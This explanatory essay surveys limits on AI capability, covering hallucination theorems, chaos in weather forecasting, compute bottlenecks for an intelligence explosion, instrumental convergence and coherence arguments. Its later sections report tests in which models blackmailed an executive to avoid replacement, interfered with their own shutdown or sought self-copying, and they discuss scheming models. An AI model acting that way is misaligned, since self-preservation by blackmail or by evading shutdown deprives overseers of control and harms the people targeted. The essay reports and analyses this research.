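AI agents in 2026 routinely write and run their own programs. A few lines of code can multiply numbers far longer than those in *Faith and Fate* or list every move for 20 disks, so these tasks no longer stop them. The computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system found in November 2026, is stronger evidence that models can handle long chains of reasoning, because a single wrong step can ruin a proof. Without tools, models still get some long calculations wrong, as people do.

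### Must language models make things up?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, relates this to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on that task, minus some correction terms. These are small if the model's probabilities match its training data and there are many more plausible wrong answers than right ones.

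Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share of facts in a new sample that would be missing from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the theorem implies that a model will get at least about 20% of questions about birthdays wrong.

This applies to base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. It does not imply that every AI system must hallucinate, since, as Kalai and colleagues note, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucinations persist largely because tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess can't lower a model's score and may raise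 it. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is 50% sure loses one point on average by guessing, so it scores higher by abstaining.

OpenAI's own figures show that a model can make far fewer false statements by abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. A version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%, so it made about a third as many false statements without getting more answers right.

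*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, proves a more sweeping theorem. It uses an argument like Turing's to construct questions that a given language model cannot answer correctly. But it counts any output except the right answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which is much less worrying than showing that no model can avoid making false claims.

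### From a theorem to a forecast

Using a theorem about one design to forecast AI requires assuming that developers will keep that design. Forecasters usually leave this assumption unstated, and publishing the theorem can make it less likely to hold, because the proof often shows what needs to change. Minsky and Papert's proofs suggested adding layers, and the theorem about transformers suggested adding more steps in sequence. Most of these changes were small. Developers kept the transformer and let it write more before answering, and they kept its unreliable output but added a test.

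The assumption can still hold for a while. Training networks with several layers did not become widely practical until the 1980s, so a forecaster in 1969 who expected little from neural networks over the next ten years would have been roughly right. But researchers were already having models write out their steps before the theorem about single-pass transformers appeared in 2022. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether anyone has a workable alternative, and can't learn that from the theorem.

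Carlini (2025) argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that nobody has found a clear upper limit on what language models can do. Physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the Moon, but no such law explains why language models should stop improving. Critics instead name tasks they say models will never manage, and models often manage them soon afterwards. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, had made such predictions himself. He once believed a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

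Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should write down in advance which achievement would change their mind. This is good advice because it stops people from moving the limit after a model passes it. But the record of broken predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are more likely to remember a prediction that failed dramatically than one that still holds. In March 2025, Carlini thought that models might outperform experts at most intellectual work within five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He still expected some fundamental obstacle to exponential progress, but admitted he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

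## How far do chaos, experiments and waiting limit a superhuman AI?

Some bounding arguments are about the limits on what any intelligence can achieve in the world, whatever its design. They rest on facts that developers cannot change, such as how quickly errors grow in the atmosphere or how long a patient takes to respond to a drug. The two most common arguments are that some systems are too chaotic to predict and that research has to wait for experiments. Both limits are real, but an AI can often get around them by acting differently or by needing fewer experiments.

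### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by δ₀, the error after a time t is about:

> δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The error grows at a rate set by the constant λ, doubling every 0.69/λ. It stops growing when it is as large as the system's normal variation. By then the forecast is no better than a guess from past averages.

Suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a thousandfold. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measurements a thousand times as precise extend it to about 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it to about 30. An AI might extract more information from the same instruments, but each thousandfold improvement in precision still adds only about ten days.

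This formula sets no fixed limit, because more precision always extends the forecast a little. Forecasts have a fixed limit only if the smallest errors grow fastest, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz claimed in 1969. For example, suppose an error the size of a large storm ruins the forecast in 5 days, an error half that size takes 2.5 days to grow as large as the storm, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, never exceeds 10 days, however small the first error.

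### The two-week weather limit

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. In more recent simulations, the limit is between 15 and a little over 20 days.

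Researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to test how far ahead weather can be forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts over 32 days. These forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met a common standard of practical usefulness for 27.5 days.

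This shows that some starting conditions lead to accurate forecasts far beyond two weeks. No forecaster could have used them at the time, because finding them required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day.

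Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much. So a good fit does not show whether the error was in the measurements or the model. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that at least some of the corrections were real.

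AI weather models may also be a poor way to test Lorenz's claim. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models usually lack the very fast growth of small errors, because their training data leave out small and rapid changes in the atmosphere. A version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour steps gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In a version with one-hour steps, errors grew faster, more like they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

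Small errors may grow slowly in a model but not in the real atmosphere. However, Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with the real weather and argue that the simplest explanation for such a long match is that small errors affect large weather patterns only weakly. The two-week limit is now in serious doubt, but nobody has beaten it with a forecast made in advance.

Another supposed limit on weather forecasting has clearly proved wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas today's AI models train on about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, but people took it as a limit on all forecasting methods. Neural networks instead learn how weather patterns change over a few hours, and can apply what they learn from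 one region to another.

The practical gains in weather forecasting in 2026 were for forecasts well under two weeks ahead. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. This doesn't test the two-week limit, but an extra day of warning helps anyone who has to evacuate a city.

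### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can act on a chaotic system may not need a long forecast. Suppose deviations from a planned path double every day. Each morning an AI measures the deviation to within 1 unit and pushes the system back by the amount it measured. At most 1 unit of deviation remains, and it grows to at most 2 units by the next morning. Without these corrections, a 1-unit deviation would grow to about 1,000 units in ten days. The AI can keep the system near the path for years while forecasting only one day ahead. The system's sensitivity helps, because small pushes have large effects.

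People also handle chaos by preparing for whatever happens. A farmer cannot know whether it will rain on a particular day six weeks from now, but can build a reservoir. Average rainfall is much easier to predict than the rain on one day, and the average determines how large the reservoir should be.

Steering requires frequent measurements and some way to push the system, and nobody has either on the scale needed to control the world's weather. Steering is also harder against an opponent, who can make unpredictable moves by using a good random-number generator, or undo each push by reacting faster. Chaos is therefore a serious limit on an AI that must predict a distant event in detail, but a much weaker one on an AI that can keep measuring and adjusting.

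### Amdahl's law

Some tasks take time even when the outcome is easy to predict. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

> speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 95 spent on thinking, programming and writing, and 5 on waiting for an experiment, so p = 0.95. If an AI does the first part 10 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 weeks, a speedup of 6.9. If it does that part 100 times as fast, the project takes about 6 weeks, a speedup of 16.8. Even if the AI does its part instantly, the 5 weeks of waiting remain, so the speedup cannot exceed 20.

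The arithmetic is certain, but p depends on how people organise the work. If the AI designs an experiment that gives the same answer in one week, the limit rises from 20 to 100. Few waits are as fixed as the light-speed delay between two processors. A trial of whether a drug improves five-year survival is one of the harder waits to shorten, because it takes five years unless some earlier sign reliably predicts the result.

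Forecasters know little about how long most physical projects would take with AI workers. Epoch AI could name only one public analysis that estimates this for a specific technology, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system. Binder estimates that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system's size in weeks. If he is right, the time people now take to build power stations is a poor guide to how long an AI would have to wait for energy.

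### Do automated researchers need more computers?

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that once AIs can do all the work of AI researchers, they might improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Critics reply that new algorithms must be tested on computers. On this view, a million brilliant researchers sharing one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

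Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the following formula:

> Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is below zero and compute stays fixed, the pace has a ceiling however much labour the company adds. Amdahl's law is the special case with ρ = −1, K = 1, L = s and α = 1 − p.

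The table gives the pace of progress with fixed compute and α = 0.5.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Critics at Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would soon end. In the table, that figure limits progress to about six times its present pace.

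Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of only eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, which would already reach the ceiling for ρ = −0.4.

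Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Critics can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, although companies hired many more researchers in those years, and that could have hidden a weaker bottleneck.

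Forethought considers a value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, which means limited compute would mainly slow the later stages of an intelligence explosion. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent AIs from improving very quickly once they automate AI research.

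### Estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the bottleneck from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have switched heavily towards compute.

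They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means extra labour can make up for scarce compute, and a value below 1 means progress has a ceiling. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

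The two results differ sharply, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

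In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much AI must help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this figure is rising. They call this a rough calculation and list experimental compute among the bottlenecks that could lower the figure later.

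Some work leaves the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour but omits limits on experimental compute. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, notes that experts disagree widely and calls for direct tests. A company could run such a test by giving similar research teams very different amounts of compute and comparing their progress.

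### TasteVal

A better researcher may need fewer experiments to reach the same result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The tested AI designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard.

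Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours on the chip to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before.

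This shows that better choices can get the same result from fewer experiments, which is evidence against treating compute as a fixed limit on research. In the formula above, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect as 2.3 times as much compute. With ρ = −0.2, that gain would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 74 times the present pace. But it would not remove the ceiling, and TasteVal does not measure ρ.

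One of its side experiments comes closer to measuring substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, reason much more between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

Ideas are also far easier to test in these tasks than in most frontier research. A company may need thousands of chips to learn whether a method works at full scale, while TasteVal used one chip. Each task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. However, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the score.

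None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a newly invented method. The best ones mostly combined or adapted published ideas. The same was true of the human submissions, so the tasks may not have given anyone much reason to invent something. The tasks also don't test whether an AI can choose a problem worth working on.

If the recent trend continued and applied to frontier research, it would change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. When they added it to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, progress became self-sustaining under most of the assumptions they tried, provided that AI ran all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments,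 progress was not self-sustaining under any of those assumptions.

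## Will capable agents of any design seek the same means?

Chaos and slow experiments limit what an AI can achieve, but not what it will try to do. Some researchers think we can partly predict what it will try to do without knowing how it works or what its goals are. They rely on a convergence argument, which holds that systems of different designs will come to share some property because success requires or favours it. On this argument, capable agents would protect themselves, gather resources and gain power, because these help with almost any goal. The tendency exists in simple mathematical models, but it is weaker than many people have claimed, and it does not by itself show that an AI will seek power over people.

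### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky gives a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's next move, and would make the same guess for any other grandmaster. But the weak player can still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

Chess ratings put a number on this. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than the other's, then:

> expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

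Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, 351 points above the 2500 that a grandmaster needs, so the formula gives him an expected score of 0.88 against a player rated 2500. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics, and it works equally well for people and chess programs.

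The prediction requires knowing that Kasparov wants to win. Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because his friend wants him to catch the flight and knows the way. If he did not know where the driver wanted to go, he could not predict where they would end up.

We may not know a future AI's goals, so researchers have tried to predict some of the steps it would take whatever those goals are. Similarly, a driver who is low on fuel will probably stop for more, wherever they are going.

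### Instrumental convergence, step by step

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012, under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. A capable AI agent has goals and chooses the actions that it expects to achieve them.
2. Intelligence does little to restrict what those goals are. A very capable agent could want to cure cancer or to make paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
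3. Some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
4. Many capable agents will therefore probably pursue these means.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the fourth step does not follow from the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. To predict what an agent will pursue, we have to know what it would give up or risk in the attempt, which depends on its goals.

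Thorstad also points out that an argument for catastrophe needs a stronger fourth step, in which agents seek these means so intensely that success would permanently disempower humanity. Agents could seek them less intensely, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies usually do when we don't know the reward function.

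Suppose an agent can press a red button, which shuts it down for good, or a green button, which lets it choose any one of n other outcomes. It cares only about where it ends up. If we draw the n + 1 rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is shutdown with probability 1/(n + 1), so:

> P(green is the best choice) = n/(n + 1)

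With one outcome behind the green button, the probability is 50%. With three it is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%.

The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown and two other outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of these. In the other four, one of the other outcomes gets it, so green is the better choice. In general, whenever the smaller set of options contains the best outcome, swapping its rewards with those of a matching part of the larger set puts the best outcome in the larger set. The larger set therefore contains the best outcome in at least half of the assignments.

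Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, going right is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. They also define the power of a state s:

> Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is very close to 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose among three final outcomes has a power of 3/4.

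Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action keeps more options open but is a detour for most goals, so it is optimal with probability only 1/3.

### From optimal policies to real agents

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its world, that it acts optimally, and that every way of assigning the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks break the first assumption and that trained systems rarely meet the second. The third leaves out developers' efforts to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

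In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that do not act optimally, as long as changing their settings can redirect them to different outcomes. This removes the least realistic assumption, but the argument still depends on counting settings as if training were equally likely to produce each one.

Turner later decided that the focus on optimal policies had been a serious mistake. Training need not produce the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Similarly, the best brain for reproduction might contain a huge amount of knowledge at birth, but this does not help us predict what babies know. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally.

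Thorstad objects to the counting. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 997 states and there are three outcomes outside it, the best outcome under random rewards is in Dreamland 99.7% of the time.

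If real agents would behave this way, designers could solve the problem with a few lines of code. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents choose, both here and in the original example. Nobody knows what n should be for a real decision, so the formula n/(n + 1) cannot give a probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. The argument still supports the weaker point that shutdown rules out most of the things an agent might want to do.

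### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. This result is consistent with Turner's theorem, which applies when the agent can choose again later. If the green button led to one of the n outcomes at random, the agent would be no more likely to press it than the red one.

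Gallow finds three biases:

- The agent leaves less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value close to the average, so it is less often the best of several acts. In one example with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.
- It prefers to have more choices later. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days. The first prize is the best only a fifth of the time, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 80%.
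- It tends to keep its present desires. Suppose that changing them would make it choose A, while keeping them leaves it free to choose A or B. There are three possible results, and it can reach two of them by keeping its desires. If all three are equally likely to be the best, it keeps them two thirds of the time.

None of these is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and gets the same choice each time it survives. Stopping ends the game, whereas playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Acquiring resources can also be irrational, as it would be for an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible to stop and acquire a dairy.

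Even the third bias is controversial. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue one of its goals. But an agent that plans ahead, as Gallow's does, compares the results of keeping and changing its desires while it still has them. Such an agent will usually keep them, whether or not rationality requires it to plan ahead.

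The claim that resources promote most goals depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

### When power is worth seeking

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one situation allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

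Real choices usually open some options and close others, and then there may be no fact about which choice gives an agent more power. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of favouring one |
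|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

One agent wants protection against the worst outcome, and another wants a better chance of the best one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

The problem nearly disappears when an agent could gain almost absolute power, which would let it bring about its favourite outcome, whatever that is. The agent still has to weigh the risk. If it expects 10% of the value of its best outcome by behaving peacefully, and failure would leave it with nothing, a bid for absolute power is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. If it already expects 95%, the chance must be above 95%. The argument is therefore most predictive for an AI that is far more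 capable than everyone else and unhappy with its prospects, and much less so for one AI among many powerful rivals.

Power also doesn't have to come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other.

### Must a capable agent maximise utility?

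Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it gives every outcome a number and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average. AIXI does this by definition, but it is not obvious that other capable agents must.

The usual reason to expect capable agents to maximise expected utility is that other agents waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap. Starting with A, it pays to swap for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with what it started with and three dollars less. Many writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" which supposedly prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can lose money this way.

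Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. People most often cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four axioms. That theorem is not about exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

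People often seem to break this axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A trader might try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, which would leave the owner a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule avoids all such losses without completing its preferences.

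Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should cover results linking sensible behaviour to utility maximisation. This dispute is mostly about words. Thornley is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. But the argument for instrumental convergence can still hold, because an agent with incomplete preferences may still find money or computing power useful.

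Designers may be able to use the gap in the theorems. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they would not give anything up to influence the timing. Such agents, if developers can build them, will be capable systems that the argument does not cover.

### Counting the goals that training could produce

Developers train an AI rather than drawing its goals at random, so the argument also needs an account of which goals training produces. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers models that behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, whereas few goals are the ones developers intended, so a simple count suggests that training will usually produce a goal they didn't intend.

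Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove neural networks cannot learn. In the earlier example with strings of three digits, counting the possible rules gives the learner only a one-in-eight chance of finding the one that continues the pattern. For photographs the chance would be practically zero, but networks learn to recognise them well because training favours some rules over others.

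Thorstad makes a similar point about people. He would help an old lady across the street, not rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one.

These objections show that a count alone gives no probability. Carlsmith did not rely on a strict count, though. He argued more loosely that many goals would produce good behaviour in training and that we don't know enough about training to dismiss them, and he put the chance of such a model at about 25%. A network that learns patterns well may also still not learn the goal its developers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, because it had learned a simple pattern that fitted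 its training but was not the one they intended.

Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow into catastrophic ones, because language models understand human values much better than that agent did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But this tests what a model writes when someone asks about ethics, and the model may act differently when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

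### What AI systems have done in tests

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models noted that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, so moral understanding is not enough to prevent such behaviour.

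Models from rival companies chose the same means, as instrumental convergence predicts. However, these models are far from independent. Most use similar architectures and learned from overlapping text, which includes many stories about machines that fight for survival. The researchers also designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious option and others were hard to find. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the trials where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

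Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown to finish a simple task, even when their instructions forbade it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of this experiment and found that the behaviour disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. The result also fits instrumental convergence, since a model whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, and the clearer instruction changes that goal.

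In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (January 2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz gave Qwen3 models tasks that offered chances to avoid shutdown, copy themselves or pursue similar aims. One model did so on 82% of the tasks when a short addition to the prompt encouraged this behaviour, and on 3% when a different addition discouraged it. This large difference suggests that the model was mostly responding to cues in the prompt rather than following a fixed drive to survive.

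To tell convergence from habit, researchers would have to change whether a means is useful while changing the task's wording as little as possible. An agent that reasons about means should stop protecting itself or gathering resources when this no longer helps. A habit would continue, as it did in the agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for. The experiments described here mostly varied the instructions or the threat, so they cannot settle the question. The answer matters to developers because they may be able to train a habit away, but a means that serves many goals can reappear whenever an agent has one of those goals.

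## Will capable learners of any design model the world alike?

Instrumental convergence concerns what capable agents will try to do, but researchers have also argued that capable systems will converge in what they know. One claim is that any capable agent must contain a model of its world, and another is that different systems will arrive at similar models. Neither claim implies the other. For example, every agent might need a model, but those models might be very different. If both claims were true, people could expect to find familiar concepts inside an AI of unknown design.

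### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove the claim in their title, and hoped it would give brain science a theoretical basis. They counted a regulator as successful if it made the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. The proof has three steps:

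1. Suppose that in some state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another.
2. By shifting towards whichever outcome is more common overall, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable. It was therefore not optimal.
3. So all the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random achieves nothing, and the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state.

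Conant and Ashby call this rule for turning states into actions a "model". That is much less than most people mean by the word, because a regulator that takes the same action in every state also follows such a rule. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so the regulator never has to infer it.

A commenter on the post also objected to the definition of success, using the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A hard-working crew leaves them clean on 70% of days, while an idle crew leaves them filthy every day. The entropy is 0.88 bits with the hard-working crew and zero with the idle one, so by that definition the idle crew is the better regulator. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but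 it makes the slogan much less interesting.

Wentworth proves a stronger result under four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions, it has to remember early information until later information arrives, it stores as little as possible, and the later information can determine which of many different tasks it faces. Its memory must then be equivalent to the probability of each state of the system, given what it has seen. This is a real model of the system, but no practical system is known to make optimal decisions with the least possible memory.

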